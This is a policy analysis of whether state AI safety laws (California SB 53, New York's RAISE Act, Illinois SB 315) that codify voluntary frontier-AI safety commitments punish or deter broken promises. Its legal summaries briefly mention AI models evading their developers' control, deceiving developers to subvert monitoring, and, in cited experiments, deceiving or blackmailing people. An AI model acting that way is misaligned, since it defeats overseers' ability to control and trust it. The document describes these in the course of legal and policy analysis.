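# Turning voluntary AI safety promises into law: does it punish and deter broken promises?

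## The argument and the promises it concerns

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test new models before release, guard them against theft, publish the test results and hold back any model they could not make safe. No law required any of this when they promised it, so the promises were voluntary commitments. Companies have since broken some of them and weakened others. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires some of the promised conduct. This is called codification, in which a legislature writes the content of a promise into a statute and attaches a legal sanction.

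One argument connects the two developments by holding that a company that breaks a safety promise provokes legislators into turning that promise into a legal duty. On this view, the new duty is a penalty for the breach, and other companies will take it into account before breaking their own promises. Whether the argument is right depends on whether a later law counts as punishment when a developer breaks a voluntary safety promise and no court or customer punishes it.

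The question still matters in practice because politicians are still asking AI companies for promises. In September 2026 the lawmakers behind the three state laws, including California state senator Scott Wiener, called on AI companies to negotiate an independently verified agreement to pace the development of more powerful models (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026). Such an agreement would depend on goodwill and reputation unless the prospect of a law also deterred companies from breaking it, in which case it would have some force from the day they signed it.

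### What the companies promised

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House on 21 July 2023. The companies would have their own staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and would share information about risks with governments and one another. They would protect model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would give users a way to recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on the capabilities and limits of each significant new model. They would also prioritise research on societal risks and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

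These promises vary widely in how definite they are. Anyone can check whether a company published a report, but it is much harder to say when a company has failed to "prioritise" something. The scope was also narrow. Where the July 2023 text mentions particular models, it covers only models more powerful than any already released, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records that eight more companies signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) and that Apple followed in July 2024. The White House changed the threshold for the September group to the most advanced model that the signing company had itself produced.

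In the July text, the companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. OpenAI reprinted the clause on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*. The plan from the start was therefore for a law to replace these promises, and even a company that kept all eight to the letter should have expected one.

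The second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to them. The signatories now included xAI and non-US companies such as Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the number of signatories at twenty in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

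The Seoul commitments were more concrete than the White House ones. Each organisation was to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to the text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework had to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the developer reduces it. It also had to set out how the developer would keep risks below those thresholds and what the developer would do if a model reached one. Each organisation promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. An outsider can therefore check whether an organisation published its framework on time and whether the framework has the required contents.

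Some developers already had such documents. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. California's and New York's laws use the term "frontier AI framework" for documents like these, in which a developer publishes its procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Before those laws, a developer could write, interpret and rewrite its framework without anyone else's approval. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance arrangements, notes that companies revise these commitments unilaterally and argues that when one laboratory lowers its standards, its rivals have a market incentive to follow. Any deterrent would have to outweigh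 that incentive.

### Why nobody could enforce the promises as such

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the White House announcement contained no enforcement or compliance mechanism. Wang and colleagues add that nobody set up a way to monitor the companies, and that the text gives no criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough. To grade the companies, the researchers had to break the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators of their own. The Seoul text is more precise, but it leaves accountability largely to the signatories, who promise to assign roles and resources for keeping their commitments. It sets no penalty and names no outside body with the power to rule that a company has failed.

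However, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and a company that publicly promises one thing and does another may be deceiving its customers. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, published within days of the White House event, argued that the Commission could enforce the pledges on this ground and "probably will". The Commission had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield schemes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States, and state authorities have nearly identical powers.

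But the offence in such a case is misleading consumers, and the unsafe conduct matters only as evidence that the statement was false. A vague pledge is hard to prove false. The political setting has also changed since 2023. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the Commission keeps its authority over deceptive claims but is following the Trump administration's aim of limiting enforcement theories that might impede AI innovation. A company considering a breach today therefore has less reason to fear enforcement than Kelley Drye supposed.

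### Breach, revision and lapse

People who say that AI companies "broke their promises" often mean different kinds of events. A breach is conduct that violates a promise still in force, such as releasing a major model without a safety report after promising to publish one with every major model. A revision is an open change to the promise's text, which may weaken the promise considerably without breaching it. "Lapse" is the general term for breaches, missed deadlines and weakening revisions.

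In the Seoul text, signatories said that their approaches "may evolve" and that they would explain changes in public updates. A developer that raises a danger threshold and publishes its reasons has kept its Seoul commitment, even though it now promises less. Making the same change without telling the public would be a breach. If a deterrent applies only to breaches, companies can easily avoid it by revising a promise before acting against it. The argument from codification therefore has much practical value only if legislators also respond to revisions that weaken promises.

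It can be hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* relays an April 2024 Politico report about four developers that had agreed, at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, to open their systems to testing before release. Three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. This was a lapse, but whether it was already a breach depends on what exactly the companies had agreed to, and by when. A lack of public evidence doesn't prove a breach either. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an indicator when they found no adequate public evidence of compliance, but they acknowledge that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish such evidence.

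### From promises to statutes

The Californian part of the story starts with a bill that failed, as Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, recounts. The main dates are these:

- **February 2024:** Wiener introduces SB 1047, which would have obliged developers to run safety tests before releasing their most powerful models.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and asks a group of researchers for recommendations. They report in June 2025.
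- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs Wiener's lighter successor bill, SB 53, as Governor Newsom's office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) announces.
- **19 December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a date given in AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. She does so on condition that the legislature amend it.
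- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **27 March 2026:** Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act, which follows the Californian law closely, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).
- **6 July 2026:** Governor JB Pritzker signs the Illinois act, SB 315. It is the first to require a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain.
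- **1 January 2027:** The RAISE Act and the Illinois act are due to take effect.

California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act put their main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies.

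None of these laws bound anyone until almost two and a half years after the first White House promises, so any burden they impose arrived late. But codification began very early. When Wiener presented SB 1047 to a legislative committee in 2024, he told the members that companies had gone to South Korea "just a few weeks ago" to make public commitments, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. He argued that the large laboratories already said they were doing, or meant to do, what the bill would require. The deadline for the Seoul frameworks was still months away, so no company could yet have missed it.

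### The four premises

The argument circulates in pieces. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* welcomed SB 53 because developers would have to follow their safety policies, where until then they had made voluntary commitments "that some seem to ignore". Adam Billen, testifying for the same bill in a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, said it would be the first to "actually hold them accountable to those promises". Neither of them says that the law punishes earlier breaches, or that the fear of it could have prevented them. To get from such remarks to a claim about deterrence takes four premises:

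1. Firms broke their promises.
2. The breaches led legislators to codify the promises.
3. Codification costs the firm that broke its promise.
4. That cost is foreseeable, and large enough to change the firm's decision.

Premise 1 can be checked against the record, provided the promises were definite enough to break. Premise 2 is a causal claim, so the order of events cannot establish it. It depends on whether the same legislators, had every company kept its word, would have passed no law, a milder one, or the same one at the same time. Their stated reasons are only partial evidence. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field", and Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, used nearly the same words. Legislators want a level playing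 field when companies behave unevenly, which may happen because some broke their promises, but also because some promised little in the first place.

The difficulty with premise 3 is that the laws apply to every large frontier developer, whatever its record, so the burden falls on the whole industry no matter who caused it. A burden works as a penalty only if it leaves the firm that broke its promise worse off than if it had kept it. If a rival that behaved well bears the same burden, the firm that broke its promise has suffered something, but it has hardly been punished for its own conduct.

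Premise 4 moves from the legislature to the company as it decides whether to skip a test or release a model early. That decision should depend on the marginal effect of the breach, meaning how much it raises the probability or severity of a law. If the law is coming anyway, its total cost should not affect the decision. Economists make this kind of comparison when they study regulatory threats, the prospect of compulsory rules if voluntary conduct falls short.

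Evidence for premise 1 also counts against premise 4, because every broken promise is a case in which the threat of legislation failed to deter. A defender of the argument can reply that companies had little reason to take the threat seriously before 2025, when no state had yet enacted such a law, and that they have since learned to do so. That reply is fair, but it makes conduct after SB 53 a better test of premise 4 than earlier conduct.

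### Three weaker claims

The full argument is easily confused with more modest claims, such as the claim that codification is good policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that later policy can rely less on guesswork. Accepting that view doesn't require believing that the law punished anyone.

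Another is that codification binds companies from now on. The final RAISE Act does require large frontier developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in the words of Davis Polk. But this duty covers only future conduct, and it applies equally to companies that kept their earlier promises and those that broke them.

The claim closest to the full argument is that turning a promise into law makes later breaches punishable. State authorities can seek fines, and in Illinois independent auditors will check whether companies comply with their own published frameworks, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes. This is ordinary legal deterrence, and it may well work, but only for promises that a statute already covers. If companies signed the pacing agreement that Wiener and the other legislators proposed in September 2026 and then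 broke a term that no statute covers, these laws would provide no fine, and a legislature's main threat would be to pass another law.

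## What the new laws turn a promise into

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required every large frontier developer to follow its own published safety framework. The law still lets the developer choose most of what the framework contains and change it later. New York and Illinois have since copied much of SB 53's wording.

### The duty to follow a framework

The central duty is in section 22757.12(a) of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. It therefore breaks the law if it has no framework, keeps its framework private, or publishes one and then ignores it. Until 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a deception case. Now it also risks a fine, and the state does not have to show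 that the developer misled any customer.

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and checking whether a model has reached them
3. applying mitigations in response to those checks
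4. reviewing the checks and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
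10. managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets round its overseers

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

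The framework duty does not cover promises about anything else. In 2023, companies told the White House that they would help users recognise AI-generated images and prioritise research on societal risks. SB 53 does not change the legal position of a company that breaks either promise. The same is true of a safety promise that a chief executive makes in a speech or blog post, unless the company also writes it into the framework.

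### What developers must disclose

A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers, those with revenue of $500 million or less, need to include only basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to fulfil their frameworks. They can put all this in the system card, the technical document that laboratories often publish alongside a model.

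This makes a promise easier to check, because a reader can compare the framework with the report. But the developer may redact whatever it must withhold to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large frontier developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment for such models.

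SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity is no defence if the company had no reasonable basis for what it said. The exemption covers only statements. If a company sincerely and reasonably believed it had followed its framework, but had not, it is not liable for saying so but can still be liable for failing to follow the framework.

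Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
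- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Skipping a promised safety test is not on the list, so a developer has no duty to report it as an incident. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office will send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The summary would not identify which company had an incident, which limits the damage to that company's reputation.

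### Who can be fined, and by whom

Section 22757.15 lists four grounds for fining a company: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with its own framework. The fine depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The statute does not define what counts as one violation. If a company released three models and skipped a promised test for each, the state could argue for three violations, and a court would have to decide.

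Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these fines, though a customer, rival company or campaign group that catches a developer ignoring its framework can report it to the Attorney General. The fines also apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones have to publish basic reports, disclose incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

A frontier developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the Attorney General, on reasonable grounds, that the company has violated the act. In a retaliation case, the employee must show that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for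 these concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one. These protections make the state more likely to hear about breaches that leave no public trace.

### What stays voluntary

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches each of the ten matters, but it doesn't set a standard for the approach, such as a test that a model must pass or a maximum level of risk. For example, a developer must explain how it uses outside evaluators, but it can comply by saying that it rarely uses them.

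SB 53 doesn't contain the Seoul rule against developing or deploying a model whose risks stay above the developer's threshold. A developer has to obey the rule only if it writes the rule into its framework. The act itself gives no official the power to stop a release or take a model off the market.

The developer can also rewrite the framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". The justification doesn't have to meet any standard, and nobody has to approve it. The same rule applies whether the change strengthens or weakens the framework.

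The Seoul commitments also let companies revise their frameworks, provided they explained the changes publicly. California's SB 53 makes that explanation compulsory and sets a deadline for it. The law therefore penalises a company for breaching its framework but allows the company to revise it.

The limits on revision are modest. A rewritten framework must still cover all ten matters, so a developer can't delete its section on thresholds. The developer must also follow the update procedure its framework describes. If that procedure requires the board to approve every change, making one without approval is itself a failure to comply. A weak justification for a change is lawful if it is honest, but a dishonest one could be a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

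### One promised test, three outcomes

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework that before it releases any new model, outside experts will check the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. When the next model is ready, the experts need another month, but a competitor is about to launch, so the developer decides not to wait.

*(a) The developer skips the test.* The promise is still in the framework, so the developer has failed to comply with its framework and faces a fine of up to $1 million. The breach is hard to hide because the transparency report must state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A truthful report exposes the breach to anyone who has read the framework, and omitting the item makes the report incomplete, which is a separate ground for a fine.

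*(b) It deletes the promise first.* The developer replaces its promise of an outside test with a statement that its own staff will assess biological risk and consult outsiders where appropriate. It publishes the new framework with a justification, perhaps that internal tests have become good enough, and then releases the model. If it believes the justification and has followed its own procedure for updates, it has violated nothing and owes no fine, even though the model has had as little outside testing as in case (a).

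The 30-day deadline runs from the modification, so on a literal reading the developer could change the framework, release the model the next day and tell the public four weeks later. The Attorney General could reasonably reply that the company must comply with the framework it has published, and that an outdated promise on its website misleads people in the meantime. A cautious company would therefore publish the change before releasing the model.

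*(c) It skips the test and says that the experts carried it out.* This involves two violations, failing to comply and making a false statement, and the state could seek up to $1 million for each. The good-faith exception doesn't protect a company that knew the test hadn't happened. It might apply to the false statement if the report's writer reasonably relied on a colleague's assurance that the test had taken place, but the state could still seek a fine for skipping the test.

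A developer that wants to avoid the test therefore has a legal reason to choose (b). This is still better than before 2026, when the same developer could have dropped the test with no statutory duty to tell anyone. The public now finds out, and the company has to give a reason that critics can attack. But if the original promise was meant to ensure that outsiders test the model, the law does not guarantee that they will.

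### Is the freedom to revise a defect?

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the law makes developers legally accountable to their own commitments and calls it a first step, but objects to Congress copying it for the whole country. The group points out that a company can discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy", even at the expense of public safety. The law also has no systematic way of verifying compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. A developer that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

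The group goes further and argues that nothing in the law would stop a company from declaring that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. That is probably an overstatement. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and courts must interpret the act liberally in favour of its purposes. The Attorney General could therefore argue that a page announcing that the company does nothing is not a framework. That argument would be harder to make against a developer with one easy test and a very high threshold, because it does have protocols and the text offers little basis for calling them inadequate.

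One argument for flexible rules is that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for this reason. A test written into the statute in 2025 might reveal very little about a model released in late 2026, and developers would have to keep running it until the Legislature amended the law. Even the definitions in SB 53 have this problem. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update them by regulation. In the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes every year, and the Legislature has to adopt them.

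This is a good argument for letting developers change their tests, but a weaker one for accepting every change. A statute could let a company replace a safeguard only if the replacement protected the public at least as well. It could also require a waiting period between announcing a weaker framework and releasing a model under it. Either rule would leave the choice of methods to the developer and make case (b) harder. The first would need an official or a court able to compare two safeguards, which SB 53 does not provide for, while the second could be enforced by checking dates.

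### New York and Illinois

DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three state laws as sharing one core template. The definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk are practically identical, and so are the ten matters. All three laws contain the same rule on revision, so the deletion in case (b) would be as lawful in New York or Illinois as in California. The main differences are in timing and enforcement:

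| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
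| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles the ten matters, while California requires only a description. This difference may have some practical effect because vague promises are hard to break. A developer that wants to avoid liability in California can write its framework in general terms, but New York could object that such a document lacks the required detail. Requiring detail still doesn't oblige the developer to promise anything protective.

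The 72 hours for reporting an incident can also start before the developer is certain that one has happened, once it has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident.

New York's larger departure is to give the job to a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the act and may adopt rules to implement it "as needed". DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this with California, where the responsible agency has no broad power to make rules, and notes that the Department has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade. The office can consider requiring further reports and publications, such as information about the aftermath of an incident. A developer that wants to report on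 internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, while a developer in California can set another reasonable schedule itself. It is doubtful that the office could go beyond disclosure and set minimum safety standards, because the examples in the text all concern information and a developer would surely challenge a rule that told it which risks were acceptable.

Large frontier developers will also need a current disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contact people. Developers share the cost of running the office, and a company that fails to file can be liable for $1,000 a day. This resembles registration more than licensing, because a company must file and pay but doesn't have to wait for approval.

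New York's law does less to help detect broken promises. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The act therefore gives no new protection to a New York engineer who reports a skipped test.

Illinois kept the audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, including with its own framework. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It then reports whether the developer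 has substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that fails to have an audit can be fined for that alone.

The legislature settled these details late. After Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns, amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications, what the audit contains and how proprietary information is protected, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. Legislators also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. In the final text, this delay applies to the framework and audit duties, while the disclosure statement, which is similar to New York's, is due from 1 January 2027.

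An Illinois auditor would have an equally good chance of catching the developer that skipped the biological-weapons test and the one that lied about it. The developer that deleted the promise would pass if it had published the change properly. The audit therefore addresses the complaint by Americans for Responsible Innovation that nobody verifies compliance, but not the complaint about standards, because the auditor compares the company's conduct with the company's own text.

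### The European Union

European law gives companies less freedom over what their safety frameworks contain. The AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for meeting those duties, and a provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way. Under the Code's text, which the site reproduces, signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework to ensure that the systemic risks of their models are "acceptable". A signatory that deleted its outside test would therefore still have to defend what remained as state of the art. The Code also prescribes some of the contents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a framework must allocate responsibility within the company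 for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). These powers far exceed California's, but the evaluation unit that would have to judge whether a framework is good enough has only 36 people, according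 to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

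## Did broken promises bring about the laws?

AI companies had broken several of their safety promises by the time Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Legislators in California and New York knew about some of these failures, but when they explained their bills, they wrote mostly about the growing power of AI models and the lack of a federal law. Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, made the plainest accusation of promise-breaking in an opinion article.

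### How companies scored on the White House commitments

The fullest record of the period before the laws is a study in which Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen White House signatories on thirty yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately judged every company on every indicator. A company earned a point only if documents it had itself published by 31 December 2024 showed that it did what the indicator describes, so leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, and the whole team discussed the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers blame it largely on the vague wording of the promises.

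| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83.3% | OpenAI |
| 80.0% | Anthropic |
| 76.7% | Google |
| 73.3% | Microsoft |
| 66.7% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53.3% | IBM |
| 50.0% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43.3% | Cohere |
| 36.7% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13.3% | Apple |

(The study prints 36.7% for Adobe, but its averages only work out if Adobe scored 50%.)

The average score was 53%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices already matched the promises more closely. If they are right, a high score doesn't show that a promise changed what a company did.

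Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no images or sound passed by default.

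These scores do not measure how often companies broke their promises, since a company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it would score zero. The researchers also sometimes gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did other things that undercut it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

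Only the public reporting commitment obliged companies to publish anything, so a missing document comes much closer to a broken promise under that commitment than under the others. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, lost points on public reporting because the researchers found no adequate report of its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses.

### Four lapses from 2025

**Google's late model card.** In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Google published the card about three weeks later. It said the first release had been experimental, but members of the public could already use the model, and the White House promise covered public releases.

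In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The company said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. This is a fairly good defence, since the July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than any already released. If GPT-4.1 was not more powerful, OpenAI departed from its usual practice but did not break those promises.

xAI promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month it published a draft and said a revised version would follow within three months. The company let the new deadline of 10 May pass without acknowledging it and published the framework in August.

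**Other missed Seoul deadlines.** *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counts twenty Seoul signatories, including four that joined after the summit. Only twelve companies had published a safety policy when METR made its count, after the deadline, so at least eight signatories had missed it.

The argument's first premise, that firms broke their promises, is therefore true, but these four lapses are modest. They all concern documents that came late or never came, and none involved a company skipping a particular safety test it had promised. The vague wording of the promises also gave Google and OpenAI some defence.

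People who followed the field knew about this unevenness. Phillips-Robins and Singer noted in *The State of State AI Law* (July 2025) that developers were not always consistent about when, or even whether, they published model cards. Legislators could easily have made this inconsistency the main argument for their bills.

### What the Californian documents contain

SB 53 opens with the Legislature's findings, which give its reasons for the law. In finding (l), the Legislature credits the major developers with voluntarily making safety frameworks an industry best practice. But it objects that not all developers report in a way that is "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, and concludes that reporting has to be mandatory and standardised.

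This is a complaint about companies' conduct, but it doesn't mention a broken promise. It applies equally to a company that promised a report and never published it, one that published a thin report, and one that never promised a report.

The complaint was also a late addition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, *SB 53* (2025), reproduces an earlier draft of the findings. In that draft, the Legislature noted only that developers "have already voluntarily committed" to creating safety protocols and releasing the results of risk assessments. It cited these promises in support of the bill and did not criticise how companies had kept them.

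The roughly twenty pages of staff comments in that analysis do not accuse any company of breaking a promise. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and experiments in which models deceived or blackmailed people. On transparency, the staff wrote that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which could make some models look safer than they are. The staff also quoted a comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about lung cancer, but a company can hide a risk without having promised anything.

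The staff argued that developers should have to publish their thresholds, and in support quoted the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, in which Google disclosed that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. They did not mention that Google had released the model weeks before it published a card, though that would have been an obvious point to make if broken promises had been their main concern.

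The comments come closest to discussing broken promises in a passage on whistleblowers. The staff quoted a warning from the governor's expert working group that a company might release a model without following its own safety policy and break no law, so an employee who reported it might have no legal protection. SB 53 now penalises this kind of breach, but the warning described it only as a possibility and named no company.

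The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection received an updated analysis for the hearing on 11 September, and its comments do not mention a broken promise either. But the bill had changed. In July it would have required large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety protocol. By September it also required them to "comply with" it, and explicitly made failure to comply with their own framework a ground for a fine. The sponsor made these changes while softening much of the rest of the bill. This is what one would expect from legislators who doubted that companies would keep their word, though the analysis gives no reason for the change.

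Senator Scott Wiener's own press releases were friendlier to the companies. The first paragraph of *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, issued on 9 July 2025, describes the new requirements as codifying the developers' own voluntary agreements, with the aim of boosting trust and accountability and levelling the playing field. A later passage links to the Seoul commitments and praises several Californian developers for "industry-leading safety practices". Wiener's office reused that passage almost unchanged in September, after the bill passed. Neither release mentions a company that had fallen short of its commitments.

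This silence is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Wiener had lost SB 1047 to a veto a year earlier and needed the same governor's signature. A bill that only requires what good companies already do looks undemanding and hard to oppose. The groups sponsoring SB 53 made this argument in a letter quoted in the July analysis, calling the bill's demands "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". People making this argument have little reason to dwell on broken promises, even if they have noticed them.

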